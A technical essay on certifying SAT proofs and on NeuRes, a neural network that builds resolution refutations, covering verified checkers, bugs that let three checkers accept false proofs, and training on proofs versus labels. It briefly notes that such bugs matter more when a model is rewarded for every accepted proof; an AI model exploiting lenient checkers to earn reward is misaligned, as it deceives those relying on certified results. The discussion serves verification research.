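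Checkers that have themselves been proved correct used to be much slower. *Certifying SAT Proofs* follows one such checker through several versions, in which its developers replaced slow functions with faster ones and proved them equivalent. Checking time on the slowest benchmark fell from 5,342 seconds to 260. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) reports that ImpCake, a formally verified real-time checker, adds less than 20% to the running time of unverified real-time checking. If this overhead and that of unverified real-time checking applied to the same formulas, a fully verified run would take up to about 50% longer than an unchecked one. Lammich adds that a checker that reads the proof as the solver writes it can use about as much memory as the solver.

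For NeuRes these costs hardly matter, because repeating a resolution takes far less work than running a neural network to choose it.

### Checkers that accept false proofs

Komendantskaya says proof checking helps when the checker is much simpler than the prover and gives strong guarantees. A checker can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Isac and colleagues wrote a C++ checker for Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks. The checker was far simpler than Marabou, but its code hadn't been proved correct and it calculated with rounded numbers. Desmartin and colleagues then wrote another checker in Imandra, a system in which they could calculate exactly and prove the checker correct.

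Philipp found that three established SAT proof checkers accept "proofs" that satisfiable formulas are unsatisfiable:

| Checker | Satisfiable formula | Accepted "proof" | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | (x1 or x2) and (not-x1 or x2) | the empty clause, with no hints | accepts the step although the hints lead to no conflict |
| lrat-trim 0.2.0 | (x1 or not-x1) and not-x1 | the empty clause, with both clauses as hints | uses the first clause, which is always true, as if it forced a value |
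| drat-trim | x8 and not-x10, with 10 written as 010 | the empty clause | reads 010 as an octal number, which turns not-x10 into not-x8 |

The first formula is true whenever x2 is true, the second whenever x1 is false, and the third whenever x8 is true and x10 is false. An ordinary solver is unlikely to write proofs like these by accident, so the defects have probably caused few wrong results. They matter more if the prover is a model that is rewarded for every accepted proof. Someone had already reported the lrat-check defect and proposed a fix. The developer of lrat-trim confirmed that the latest release had the problem but the development version didn't. Philipp had received no answer about drat-trim by November 21.

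These defects don't affect NeuRes in the same way, because a conventional routine computes its resolvents. A user has to trust that routine, as well as the code that reads the formula and the test for the empty clause. This code is small, but it is part of the same system as the prover. A separate program that rereads the formula and repeats each resolution would make the check independent.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

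Philipp found the defect in lrat-check by comparing the tool with new checkers that come with proofs of correctness. AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, wrote these checkers, and no human read the code. Philipp let the agents write what they liked but accepted their work only if it passed a checking tool, much as one would treat a neural prover under the argument for certificates.

For LRAT, the agents first used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to define when a formula is satisfiable and when a proof step is valid. They proved that if the checker accepts a proof, the formula is unsatisfiable, and Isabelle then generated a program from the definitions. Other agents wrote a faster checker in Rust and proved the same result with Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. A human reviewed the definitions, because no tool can establish that they express what people mean by "satisfiable"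 and "valid".

With two checkers, a false proof must get past both. In 14,555 test cases they always agreed, and neither accepted any of the roughly 3,200 that they had to reject. On large proofs, the Rust checker was as fast as lrat-trim when each used a single thread. On proofs of up to 150 MB, it took about an eighth as long as cake_lpr, an older verified checker. That comparison slightly favors the Rust checker, because cake_lpr's guarantee covers the machine code that the processor runs, whereas the Rust checker's guarantee depends on the Rust compiler. The timings are approximate because Philipp ran the tests on a laptop that was doing other work.

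Verifying the new checkers with Verus risked circularity, because Verus accepts a program only if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for a series of queries, and Philipp had found cases where z3 returned that answer wrongly. The agents therefore changed z3 to output certificates. They collected 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, including the new checkers, and certified every one. Each certificate passed at least one Isabelle-produced checker, whose correctness doesn't depend on Verus or z3.

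The code and assumptions that a user still has to trust are called the trusted base. For LRAT, it includes:

- 26 lines of Isabelle definitions;
- a 276-line version of the definitions for Verus;
- 324 lines that read the files and run the Isabelle checker;
- 434 lines that handle input and output for the Rust checker.

The whole Rust checker has 7,677 lines, so the part that must be trusted is fairly small. But the trusted base also includes the core of Isabelle, the compilers and the part of Verus that translates Rust programs into logic. These are much larger, though many other people use and test them.

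A verified checker can still print the wrong result. In one test, an early version of the Rust checker had two calls swapped at the end, so it printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. Verus still accepted the program because the correctness proof covered the checking but not the printed message. The agents then extended the proof to cover the choice of message, so only the few lines that print it still have to be trusted.

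The independence of the two checkers is harder to judge. All the agents used models from one family, and the agents that wrote the Rust checker had read the Isabelle definitions, so the same misunderstanding could affect both. A related problem occurred in the part of the system that handles Verus queries, where two programs read the same specially written symbol differently and the system reported a false result as certified. The agents' own tests had all passed, and a separate reviewing agent found the error by constructing an example. Using a second family of models, as Philipp suggests, would reduce the risk of shared misunderstandings.

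### A correct proof of the wrong formula

A sound checker guarantees that a particular answer is correct, without guaranteeing anything about the program that found it. Bjørner and colleagues point out that checking answers has one advantage over proving the solver correct. A verified solver can still give a wrong answer if the hardware fails during a long run, but a checker can catch the resulting error in the proof. A user can also rely on a checked answer from a solver with known bugs. The same applies to a neural network, since the check doesn't depend on how the network chose its steps.

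The guarantee applies only to the formula that the checker reads, which may not be the one the user had in mind. Philipp found an example in Sundance, a new proof-writing solver for program verification. The input contained a temporary assumption that x = 1, a command withdrawing it, and then a query about whether x could equal 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, answered "unsatisfiable", and wrote a proof that x can't equal both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified checker correctly accepted the proof, because those two statements contradict each other.

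The remedy is for the checker to read the original input instead of the solver's version of it. In *Certifying SAT Proofs*, the checker also writes out the formula it has read so that the user can compare it with the original file.

Mistakes made earlier, in translating the real question into a formula, are harder to catch. If an engineer leaves out one way a circuit can fail, the proof may be flawless but cover only the others. Philipp knows of three bugs in Verus that cause such mistakes, each of which lets a program pass verification with a false claim about what it does. Verus produces the wrong query, z3 correctly finds it unsatisfiable, and the checkers correctly certify that answer.

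Researchers can sometimes verify the translation as well. Philipp's agents verified it for formulas about fixed-length binary numbers, with one theorem that covers every step from the original input to the LRAT check. According to *PBLean* (2026), Subercaseaux and colleagues used the proof assistant Lean to verify the step from geometry to SAT for the empty hexagon theorem. This works when the original question already has a precise mathematical statement. To verify that a train's control system is safe, someone still has to decide what "safe" means.

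### When no certificate passes

A rejected certificate shows only that this attempt failed. The formula may still be unsatisfiable, and the prover may have made one bad step in an otherwise good refutation. A missing certificate is no more informative, because the prover may just have run out of time. Philipp's system labels such cases "not certified" and makes no claim about them. The correctness theorem doesn't require a checker to accept every valid proof, and a program that rejected everything would satisfy it.

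Certificates therefore replace wrong answers with missing ones. This makes a prover safe to use but not necessarily useful, since it might certify very few formulas. Users may also be tempted to trust the network's unchecked answer when it fails to produce a certificate, which probably happens on the harder formulas, where the network is most likely to be wrong.

Under the 2026 rules in the SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers in the Main track must provide certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable verdicts. In 2025, a formula counted as unsolved if the proof checker ran out of time. The competition's *Output Format* lists verified checking programs for several proof formats. Solvers whose methods can't yet produce certificates may enter an Experimental track, but they win an award only if they outperform one of the Main track's top three. The Parallel track requires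 only a satisfying assignment for satisfiable formulas, which is why Quick could compete there without proofs.

These rules also show how certificates work with an untrusted author, since the 2026 competition has separate prizes for solvers written or tuned by AI. An AI-generated solver in the Main track must meet the same certificate requirement as any other, so nobody needs to review its code before accepting its answers.

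The Pseudo-Boolean Competition accepts unchecked answers in most of its tracks. Its problems use constraints such as 3x + 2y ≥ 4, where true counts as 1 and false as 0. Clauses are a special case of these constraints. In *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), the results page for a track without certificates, the organisers warn that an "UNSATISFIABLE answer is not reliable". They check only whether another solver has found a solution, so a wrong answer goes unnoticed if every solver misses the solution.

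The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) also has tracks that count only certified answers, with limits of 100 GB per proof and five hours for checking. On the same 492 problems, one version of the solver RoundingSat solved 393 without writing proofs and 392 while writing them. The checkers confirmed 244 of its 249 "unsatisfiable" answers, which left it with 387 solved problems and first place among the certified solvers. That total was six fewer than it solved without writing proofs and 12 fewer than the 399 solved by the overall winner, Local-PB, which did not enter the certified track.

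Requiring certificates was a greater burden for some optimisation problems, where a solver must prove that no better solution exists. The solver Exact claimed to have found the best solution to 282 of them, and 35 of those claims remained uncertified. The requirement doesn't seem to have held solvers back in hardware verification. At the seminar organised by Bjørner and colleagues, Biere reported that one track of a 2024 competition in that field required certificates from every entrant, and its winner outperformed the previous best program.

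Commercial users have less reason to ask for certificates. At the same seminar, Gleixner said that customers of commercial optimisation software mostly want a good solution quickly and are unaware of any problem with wrong answers. He expected more interest where errors have serious or legal consequences, such as in kidney exchanges and auctions with fairness rules.

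## How a neural network builds a resolution proof

NeuRes builds a certificate one clause at a time, with a neural network making the choices and ordinary code carrying out the logical steps. Ghanem and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They kept NeuroSAT's graph and message-passing network but replaced the final vote with two smaller networks, a selector that picks two clauses to resolve and a decoder that proposes an assignment. The model has only about 480,000 trainable weights, most of them in the message-passing network.

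### The loop

Given a formula, NeuRes works as follows:

1. It builds the graph and runs a fixed number of rounds of message passing (32 when Ghanem and colleagues compared different selectors). Each literal and each clause then has a vector of 128 numbers, called its embedding.
2. The selector scores the available pairs of clauses and picks one.
3. A conventional routine resolves the two clauses and adds the resolvent to the formula, with a new node in the graph.
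4. The message-passing network computes an embedding for the new clause. In the more successful version, it also updates all the other embeddings.
5. In parallel, the decoder turns the literal embeddings into an assignment, and ordinary code tests it against the clauses.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the resolvent is the empty clause, an assignment passes the test, or the run reaches a step limit. If the run reaches the step limit, NeuRes gives no certified verdict.

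The decoder passes each literal's embedding e through a small network ψ and then the logistic function σ. The result, σ(ψ(e)), lies between 0 and 1 and serves as the literal's truth value. The values for x and not-x may be inconsistent, so NeuRes reads one assignment from the positive literals and another from the negated ones, and tries both.

In principle, resolution can show that a formula is satisfiable without a decoder. Resolution is refutation-complete, so if no further step gives a new clause and the empty clause has not appeared, the formula is satisfiable. But a clause can contain each variable, contain its negation or omit it, so 40 variables allow 3^40 clauses, or about 12 quintillion. A decoder that finds a satisfying assignment makes that search unnecessary. Ghanem and colleagues expected resolution to help the decoder too, since the literal in a derived single-literal clause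 must be true in every satisfying assignment. They report that resolution steps raised the success rate on satisfiable formulas by only about 2.3% in relative terms.

### A run on five clauses

In their conference slides, Ghanem and colleagues use an unsatisfiable formula with four variables:

1. A or not-B or C
2. B or C or D
3. not-A or not-B
4. not-C
5. not-D

Its graph has eight literal nodes and five clause nodes. Six pairs of clauses contain opposite literals and can therefore be resolved: 1 with 2, 3 or 4, and 2 with 3, 4 or 5. A network that found the refutation in the slides would make these choices:

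| Step | Clauses so far | Pairs it could resolve | Pair it picks | New clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 and 2, on B | 6: A or C or D |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 2 and 3, on B | 7: not-A or C or D |
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 6 and 7, on A | 8: C or D |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 4 and 8, on C | 9: D |
| 5 | 9 | 16 | 5 and 9, on D | 10: empty |

Meanwhile, the decoder outputs assignments, all of which must fail. For example, setting B to true and all other variables to false makes clause 1 false.

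This refutation is one step longer than necessary. Resolving clauses 1 and 3 on A gives "not-B or C", and resolving that with clause 2 gives "C or D" after two steps instead of three. The last two steps are the same, for a total of four. No refutation can be shorter, because deleting any of the five clauses makes the formula satisfiable, and combining five clauses takes at least four resolutions. All six pairs are valid at the start, so the network has to learn which of them leads to a short proof.

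Changing clause 5 from not-D to D makes the formula satisfiable. Clauses 1 and 3 still give "not-B or C", and resolving this with clause 4 gives not-B, so any satisfying assignment must make B false. The run ends as soon as the decoder proposes a satisfying assignment, such as D true and every other variable false.

### Three ways to pick a pair

The selector can't have a fixed number of outputs, because formulas differ in how many clauses they have and every step adds another. *Pointer Networks* (2015) used attention to solve the same problem in tasks where the output consists of positions in an input of varying length. In attention, a network computes a score for each item from that item's own vector, so the same weights work for any number of items. Ghanem and colleagues tried three selectors based on this idea.

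Cascaded attention picks one clause and then a partner for it. The score of clause j is

u · tanh(W1 q + W2 cj)

where cj is the clause's embedding, u is a learned vector, W1 and W2 are learned matrices, and q is a query that describes the current situation. For the first clause, q consists of the average of all the literal embeddings followed by 128 zeros. For the second, the embedding of the first clause takes the place of the zeros. The method extends easily to choosing three or more items, but it commits to the first clause before considering any partner.

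Selecting the two clauses one at a time can lead to a poor choice even when the network's estimates are good. Suppose the best estimate gives probability 0.4 to resolving clauses a and b, and 0.2 to resolving clause c with each of d, e and f. Clause c has the highest total, 0.6, so the selector picks it first and ends up with a pair rated 0.2 instead of the pair rated 0.4.

Full attention scores all pairs at once. If E is the matrix whose rows are the clause embeddings, the grid of scores is

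S = (E WQ)(E WK)ᵀ / √128

where WQ and WK are learned matrices. The entry in row i and column j is the score for resolving clause i with clause j. Code blocks every cell whose clauses have no opposite literals, and the selector picks the highest remaining score. In the five-clause example, the first grid has 25 cells. The six valid pairs take up 12 of them, since each pair appears in both orders, and the code blocks the other 13.

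Anchored attention first picks a variable to resolve on. The score of variable i is

u · tanh(W1 c̄ + W2 (pi + ni))

where c̄ is the average clause embedding, pi and ni are the embeddings of the variable and its negation, and u, W1 and W2 are again learned. The selector then fills a smaller grid, with the clauses that contain the variable as rows and those that contain its negation as columns. Every cell is a valid pair, and each pair appears only once.

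Anchored attention can use far fewer cells than full attention. An SR(40) formula has almost 200 clauses, so full attention starts with nearly 40,000 cells. A typical variable appears in about 25 of those clauses and is negated in roughly half of them, so the anchored grid has only about 150 cells. Even if every clause contained the chosen variable or its negation, the anchored grid would be at most a quarter the size of the full one.

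### Keeping the embeddings up to date

A new clause can change how useful old ones are. In the example, once the network has derived "C or D", not-C becomes the obvious clause to resolve with it next. Ghanem and colleagues compared two ways of accounting for this change.

With static embeddings, the new clause exchanges messages only with its own literals, and all older clauses keep their vectors. This takes little compute, but it seriously limits full attention, which scores each pair using only the two clause embeddings. The ranking of the original pairs is therefore fixed before the first step, and clauses derived later can't change it.

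With dynamic embeddings, the network runs one full round of message passing after each new clause, updating every node. If messages go first from literals to clauses and then back, as in NeuroSAT, the new clause affects its own literals in that round and the other clauses containing those literals only in the next.

The four-clause formula from the first section shows the difference between static and dynamic embeddings. Its clauses are all the combinations of x or not-x with y or not-y. As in the examples of Peltonen and Wattenhofer, message passing gives all the literals the same embedding, and the four clauses also share one. All pairs of clauses therefore get the same score, and the first choice depends only on how the code breaks ties. Suppose the network resolves the first two clauses to get x. With dynamic embeddings, the literal x now receives three messages while the others receive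 two, so its embedding changes. One round later, the two original clauses that contain x have different embeddings from the two that contain not-x. The network can then learn to resolve the two that contain not-x, which gives not-x and contradicts x. With static embeddings, the four original clauses have identical embeddings for the whole run.

Adding clauses can therefore remove ties that NeuroSAT, which works on a fixed graph, cannot break. Such ties are probably rare in NeuRes's training data, which consists of random formulas. Peltonen and Wattenhofer found that on random 3-SAT formulas, about three rounds of message passing almost always separate the literals well enough, in principle, to express a satisfying assignment. For 214 of 448 satisfiable formulas from solver competitions, no number of rounds was enough. NeuRes would start with many more ties on formulas like these, but Ghanem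 and colleagues did not test it on competition formulas.

Other neural provers use something closer to static embeddings. *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (2026) describes a neural guide for Vampire, a conventional prover for first-order logic, which extends propositional logic with statements about "all" and "some". A graph network embeds the original clauses once. A second network then computes each derived clause's embedding from those of its parents and the rule that produced it. The guide scores individual clauses and keeps them in a queue, and Vampire handles the rest of the proof search. A new clause doesn't change the embeddings of older ones, so the graph network doesn't have to be rerun after every inference. NeuRes can update all its embeddings because its formulas are small.

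### Which design works best

Ghanem and colleagues trained all six combinations of selector and embedding on 8,000 unsatisfiable formulas with 10 to 40 variables from the SR distribution, each with a refutation from the conventional solver BooleForce, called the teacher proof. They then tested them on 10,000 new unsatisfiable formulas of the same kind. In this table, proof length is the length of the network's proof divided by that of the teacher proof, averaged over the formulas that the network proved:

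| Selector | Proved, static | Length, static | Proved, dynamic | Length, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascaded attention | 14.7% | 1.87 | 37.3% | 1.79 |
| Full attention | 25.4% | 1.61 | 95.2% | 1.67 |
| Anchored attention | 28.7% | 2.12 | 60.5% | 2.28 |

Dynamic embeddings at least doubled the success rate of every selector and nearly quadrupled it for full attention. Full attention with static embeddings still failed on three quarters of the formulas, and cascaded attention with dynamic embeddings still failed on more than 60%. Ghanem and colleagues used full attention with dynamic embeddings in all their later experiments.

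Full attention probably performs best because the value of a resolution depends on both clauses together. It compares complete pairs, while cascaded attention can rule out the best pair when it chooses the first clause. Anchored attention can do the same when it chooses a variable. Ghanem and colleagues make this argument against cascaded attention, but they ran no experiment to isolate the cause. The selectors also calculate scores differently, which might explain part of the gap.

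By a rough count from the layer sizes, computing the full grid for an SR(40) formula takes about 12 million multiplications, while one round of message passing takes about 55 million. Dynamic embeddings need that round at every step anyway, so a smaller grid would save little. Because the grid grows quadratically with the number of clauses, it would require more computation than message passing above around 1,300 clauses. Long proofs could reach that number, and most industrial formulas start with far more.

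With dynamic embeddings, full attention produces the shortest proofs of the three, so the figures hardly support Ghanem and colleagues' claim that its gain comes with longer proofs. Its proofs are slightly longer with dynamic embeddings than with static ones (1.67 against 1.61), but the static average covers only the quarter of formulas that the static version could prove, which were probably easier.

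The reason anchored attention leads with static embeddings is less clear. Ghanem and colleagues point out that two derived clauses with no variable in common may never have exchanged messages, directly or through their literals, so full attention has to compare clauses whose embeddings contain nothing about each other. They prove that this can't happen in an anchored grid, where all the clauses share a variable. But clauses with no variable in common have no opposite literals either, so full attention already blocks those pairs. Anchored attention might instead lead because it can still adapt during a run, since static updates change the literal embeddings it uses to pick a variable. However, cascaded attention also uses literal embeddings, and it came last. The lead is only 3.3 percentage points and there is only one figure for each design, so chance differences in training could explain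 it.

### Why a bad choice can't produce a false proof

NeuRes is sound because the network only selects pairs of existing clauses, and a conventional routine derives the new clause from each pair. Since resolution is sound, the empty clause can appear only if the original formula is unsatisfiable. NeuRes reports a satisfying assignment only after code has confirmed that it makes every clause true.

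The soundness guarantee doesn't depend on training. It would hold even for a network with random weights, though such a network would rarely finish a proof of more than a few steps. A trained network can still derive clauses that it never uses, and a run can end without a certificate even if a short refutation exists. Resolution is refutation-complete, but a selector that always picks the highest-scoring pair may never reach the pairs that a refutation requires.

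Masking invalid pairs mainly saves time, because it ensures that each step of full attention produces a clause. Soundness depends on the resolution routine. If the selector picked two clauses without opposite literals, a correct routine would find nothing to resolve and could reject the step.

This division of labour distinguishes NeuRes from a network that writes out a proof as text. Such a network could write a clause that doesn't follow from earlier ones, and only a later check would reveal the error. NeuRes can't produce such a clause, so a finished proof never has to be discarded because of one bad step. The drawback is that the network has to choose every resolution separately.

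### What an independent check still adds

The argument for soundness holds only if the code is correct. For example, the clauses "x or y" and "not-x or not-y" are both true when x is true and y is false. Resolving them on x gives "y or not-y", which is always true and therefore useless. A faulty routine that cancelled both opposite pairs at once would return the empty clause and "prove" that a satisfiable formula is unsatisfiable. This bug is hypothetical, but it would be easy to write, and nothing in the network would prevent it.

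Someone who receives only the finished proof also cannot tell which code produced it. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) distinguishes between what a user might trust about the output's form, that it is a resolution proof, and about its correctness, that it refutes the given formula. The form is usually easy to ensure, since many programming languages can enforce it automatically. Correctness must be checked against the formula, and the Sundance error that Philipp found illustrates why the checker should read that formula from the original input.

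An independent check is easy to add, because each of NeuRes's steps fits on one line of an LRAT file, with the two parent clauses as hints. With A to D written as 1 to 4, the refutation in the table becomes:

```
6 1 3 4 0 1 2 0
7 -1 3 4 0 2 3 0
8 3 4 0 6 7 0
9 4 0 8 4 0
10 0 9 5 0
```

Each line gives the new clause's number, its literals and then the hints, as in the earlier LRAT example. A user could therefore check NeuRes's proofs with one of the formally verified LRAT checkers from the previous section, without trusting NeuRes's code.

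The work of such a check grows with the length of the proof, because a conventional checker has to read all of it. In the multi-prover protocol, the verifier instead queries several provers about an encoded version of the proof. The verifier's work then grows only with the size of the formula, but the provers have to evaluate the encoding many times. That could be worthwhile for huge proofs, but NeuRes's proofs are short enough to read in full.

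*The Refutation Gap* (2026) uses a SAT solver to find optimal circuits and counts a result as proved only if drat-trim, which shares no code with the solver, accepts the refutation. Drat-trim accepted all 111 refutations it checked, and the results all agreed with those from earlier unchecked runs. With this check, readers don't have to trust the solver, but they still have to trust drat-trim, which is one of the checkers in which Philipp found a defect.

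### The step limit

NeuRes needs a limit on steps because a network that ran long enough could find a refutation by brute force. For unsatisfiable formulas, Ghanem and colleagues stopped each run at four times the length of the teacher proof. For the five-clause formula, the network would get 20 steps if the teacher proof had five steps, and 16 if the teacher proof were the four-step refutation. For satisfiable formulas, the limit was twice the number of variables, or 80 steps for a formula with 40 variables.

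This is a reasonable way to compare selectors, since it gives harder formulas more steps and measures every design against the same standard. But users can't apply it to a new problem, because they learn the length of the teacher proof only after a conventional solver has refuted the formula, and by then they no longer need NeuRes to refute it. Even choosing between the two rules requires knowing whether the formula is satisfiable, which is what the user wants to find out.

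The 95.2% success rate therefore depends on a step limit that a user would have to replace. A fixed limit would be too low for some formulas and needlessly high for others, so the success rate would change. It could well rise, because NeuRes failed on the other 4.8% of formulas only by running out of steps, and some of them might have needed just a few more. *The Refutation Gap* reports a similar effect in proof checking, where about 3% of the refutations at first seemed to fail because the checker reached its time limit on four large proofs. All four passed when the checker was allowed to finish. For tests on larger formulas, Ghanem and colleagues replaced the teacher-based limit with one of 1,000 iterations.

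## Training on proofs compared with training on labels

NeuRes was trained on 16,000 formulas, each with a certificate, and did better on the same test than NeuroSAT, which was trained on millions of formulas labeled only as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Ghanem and colleagues attribute this to the certificates, arguing that a network that learns to prove builds better internal representations, from far less data, than one that only learns to classify. Their results fit that explanation, but the comparison changed several things at once, and evidence from elsewhere only partly supports the argument.

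### The two training signals

Under label supervision, the network outputs a probability p that the formula is satisfiable. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

−log p if the formula is satisfiable, and −log(1 − p) if it isn't.

A network that outputs p = 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on either member of an SR pair. The loss doesn't depend on how the network computed p.

For an unsatisfiable formula, NeuRes instead learns from a teacher proof with T steps. At step t the network gives every available pair of clauses a probability. If pt is the probability of the pair that the teacher resolved, the loss for the whole proof is

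−(1/T) · Σ γ^(T−t) · log pt

where the sum runs over all T steps and γ is 0.99. The factor γ^(T−t) gives the last step full weight and earlier steps less. In a proof of 100 steps, the first has a weight of about 0.37. Ghanem and colleagues chose this weighting because a formula tends to get easier as resolution adds clauses to it. After each step, the code resolves the teacher's pair, whatever pair the network preferred. This practice is known as teacher forcing.

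For a satisfiable formula, the target is a satisfying assignment from the same solver. If the decoder gives variable v the value av at a given step, the loss for that variable is −log av when the target assignment makes v true and −log(1 − av) otherwise. NeuRes averages this loss over the variables, then over the steps with the same weights as before. The assignment loss is the label loss applied to every variable at every step.

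Neither of these losses contains the verdict.

### How much information a proof contains

A satisfiability label carries at most one bit, and exactly one in SR data, where half the formulas are satisfiable. A proof can carry far more. Choosing one of the 19,900 pairs that 200 clauses form takes log2(19,900), or about 14 bits, so a proof with 100 such choices can carry about 1,400 bits. A satisfying assignment for 40 variables carries at most 40 bits.

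Measured in bits, NeuRes's training set is larger than its formula count suggests. If its 8,000 refutations averaged 100 steps, they would contain up to 11 million bits, comparable to several million labels. Proof supervision looks hundreds of times more efficient than label supervision when we count formulas, but most of that advantage disappears when we count bits.

But 1,400 bits is an upper bound, and much of it is probably redundant. NeuRes can only select pairs with opposite literals, so an SR(40) formula has roughly 6,000 pairs to choose from, and each choice takes under 13 bits. Many of the remaining bits record arbitrary decisions. The five-clause refutation in the previous section involved choices among 6, 9, 13, 15 and 16 pairs, or about 17 bits. Its first two steps could have come in either order, and it could have used not-D before not-C at the end without getting longer, so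 two of the 17 bits give no information about how to refute the formula. This waste grows quickly in longer proofs, since ten independent steps can come in 10! orders, which is almost 22 bits.

Other bits reflect how the solver works. When nothing favors one variable over another, a solver may choose by variable number. NeuRes's graph leaves out this numbering, so the network can't learn to predict the choice. And once the network has learned a general rule, such as using single-literal clauses early, it learns little from further steps that follow the rule.

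Written reasoning has the same property. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound of N · log2 V bits on the information in an explanation of N tokens, where V is the vocabulary size, and adds that the constraints of language make the real amount substantially lower.

A better measure is how often an example exposes a wrong hypothesis. Suppose a network has learned a flawed procedure that gives the wrong verdict on 5% of formulas but takes a wrong step on 50% of them. A label exposes the flaw on one formula in 20, while a worked solution exposes it on one in two. *CoT Information* (2025) develops this idea for a learner that keeps only the hypotheses consistent with the labels and steps it has seen. The value of a worked solution relative to a label alone is a ratio that is never below 1 but can be close to it. The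 ratio depends on the task, and nobody seems to have estimated it for resolution proofs. The theory also assumes one correct sequence of steps for each input, but a formula can have many good refutations, and a network that produces a different one isn't wrong.

### NeuRes and NeuroSAT on 40 variables

NeuRes has 128 more weights than NeuroSAT, so size can't explain a difference between them. Ghanem and colleagues trained NeuRes on 8,000 unsatisfiable and 8,000 satisfiable formulas with 10 to 40 variables and tested it on SR(40). To compare verdicts without certificates, they also trained a small classifier on top of the trained NeuRes model.

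| | NeuRes | NeuroSAT |
|---|---|---|
| Training formulas | 16,000 | millions |
| Satisfiable, certified | 96.8% | 70% |
| Unsatisfiable, certified | 99.6% | none |
| All, certified | 98.2% | not applicable |
| Satisfiable, predicted correctly | 84.28% | 73% |
| Unsatisfiable, predicted correctly | 99.2% | 96% |
| All, predicted correctly | 91.65% | 85% |

The predictions are the better test of the claim about representations because both networks are doing the same task. NeuRes has an error rate of 8.35%, more than 40% lower than NeuroSAT's 15%.

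The certified results reflect both the quality of each network's representations and the time it gets. On a satisfiable SR(40) formula, NeuRes can test new assignments at each of up to 80 steps, whereas NeuroSAT's 70% comes from a single decoding. When Ghanem and colleagues allowed both networks up to 1,000 iterations, both solved nearly all the satisfiable SR(40) formulas, so NeuRes's lead on these formulas is mostly in speed.

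### Other explanations for the gap

The comparison's largest weakness is that Ghanem and colleagues took NeuroSAT's results from the original paper instead of retraining it on their 16,000 formulas. NeuroSAT was originally trained on millions of formulas, but it may not have needed that many. *G4SATBench* trained the same architecture on 160,000 labeled formulas with 10 to 40 variables, and it classified 96% of new ones correctly. That figure isn't directly comparable with 91.65%, because the test included smaller, easier formulas, but it suggests that the real difference in data is closer to a factor of ten than to hundreds.

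Label training can also be quick. *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (2024) reports that a network similar to NeuroSAT matched its 85% in 34 minutes on one A100 processor when trained on small formulas before larger ones. The original implementation took 5 hours 23 minutes. NeuRes trained for about six days on the same type of processor. When a generator can supply unlimited formulas, processor time is scarcer than training data, and label training uses much less of it.

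A second explanation is that NeuRes also had better targets for the satisfiable formulas, so part of its gain could come from the assignments rather than the proofs. In *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) trained variants of NeuroSAT on 50,000 SR formulas, half of them satisfiable, and tested them on formulas with exactly 40 variables. Their best network trained on assignments solved 68.8% of the satisfiable ones, about what NeuroSAT achieved after training on millions of labels. Training on assignments alone therefore seems to need far less data. NeuRes still did much better with fewer assignments, but it had more attempts per formula, and the networks differ in other ways.

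The tested version of NeuRes had probably also learned from proofs other than the teacher solver's. Its refutations averaged 1.15 times the length of the solver's, which matches the version for which Ghanem and colleagues replaced the solver's proofs with shorter ones found by the network. The version that only imitated the solver averaged 1.67 times.

Finally, the benefit might come from having derived clauses available, however the network was trained. *G4SATBench* also added a solver's learned clauses to the formulas and trained NeuroSAT on the usual labels. Its accuracy reached 100% on formulas with 40 to 200 variables, compared with 84.57% for a network trained on the original formulas and tested on the extended ones. This shows that a label can be enough when the input contains the right clauses, but it is only weak evidence about reasoning, because the extended formulas are very easy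 after a solver has done most of the solving.

A better-controlled experiment would train one architecture on the same 16,000 formulas four times: with labels, with labels and assignments, with labels and proofs, and with all three. Each version would run for the same number of steps at test time. Without that experiment, the safest reading is that NeuRes learned more per formula from proofs and assignments together than NeuroSAT learned from labels, by an unknown margin.

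Training on proofs requires a solver to produce every teacher proof, but the labels in SR data come from a solver too. BooleForce refutes an unsatisfiable SR(40) formula in about 5 milliseconds, so 8,000 refutations take about 40 seconds. Relying on a solver would matter for formulas that solvers can't refute in reasonable time, because there would be no teacher proofs to learn from.

### Parity: enough information but no usable signal

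The parity problem is a clear theoretical example of a task that networks learn easily from steps and hardly at all from answers. Someone secretly picks 15 of the 30 positions in a string of bits, and the answer for each string is whether those positions contain an odd or even number of ones. There are about 155 million possible sets, so identifying the right one takes only 27 bits, and a few dozen labeled strings normally suffice. Each label gives a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly.

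Networks instead learn through many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the loss. In parity, a guess that has 14 of the 15 positions right agrees with the correct answer on exactly half of all strings, no better than a guess with none right. The gradient, which determines each adjustment, is therefore almost the same whichever set is correct. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) extends earlier proofs of this to training on a finite sample. It shows that if each gradient has a tiny error, chosen in the least helpful way, no method that relies on a polynomial number of gradients can learn the task from answers.

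Intermediate steps make the task much easier to learn. For a secret set of eight positions, the solution can combine their values in four pairs, then combine the four results in two pairs, and then combine the last two. The learner then has a separate target for each of the seven results, and each result depends on only two earlier values. Kim and Suzuki prove that with teacher forcing, a one-layer transformer learns the whole task in a single update. Their transformer has a built-in component that computes the parity of two bits, so it only has to learn which values to combine.

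Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, reach a similar conclusion about error on new data. Their upper bound on this error for parity grows linearly with string length if the model writes intermediate steps, and exponentially if it doesn't. A large upper bound doesn't prove that the error is large, and theirs applies to an idealised learner.

Counting bits can't settle whether proofs or labels are better for training because, as parity shows, labels may contain all the information a learner needs in a form that gradient training can't use. Gradient training can evidently use the labels of SR formulas, since NeuroSAT's accuracy on them rose well above 50%. A resolution proof also differs from the steps in a parity problem because it is one of many proofs that would have worked.

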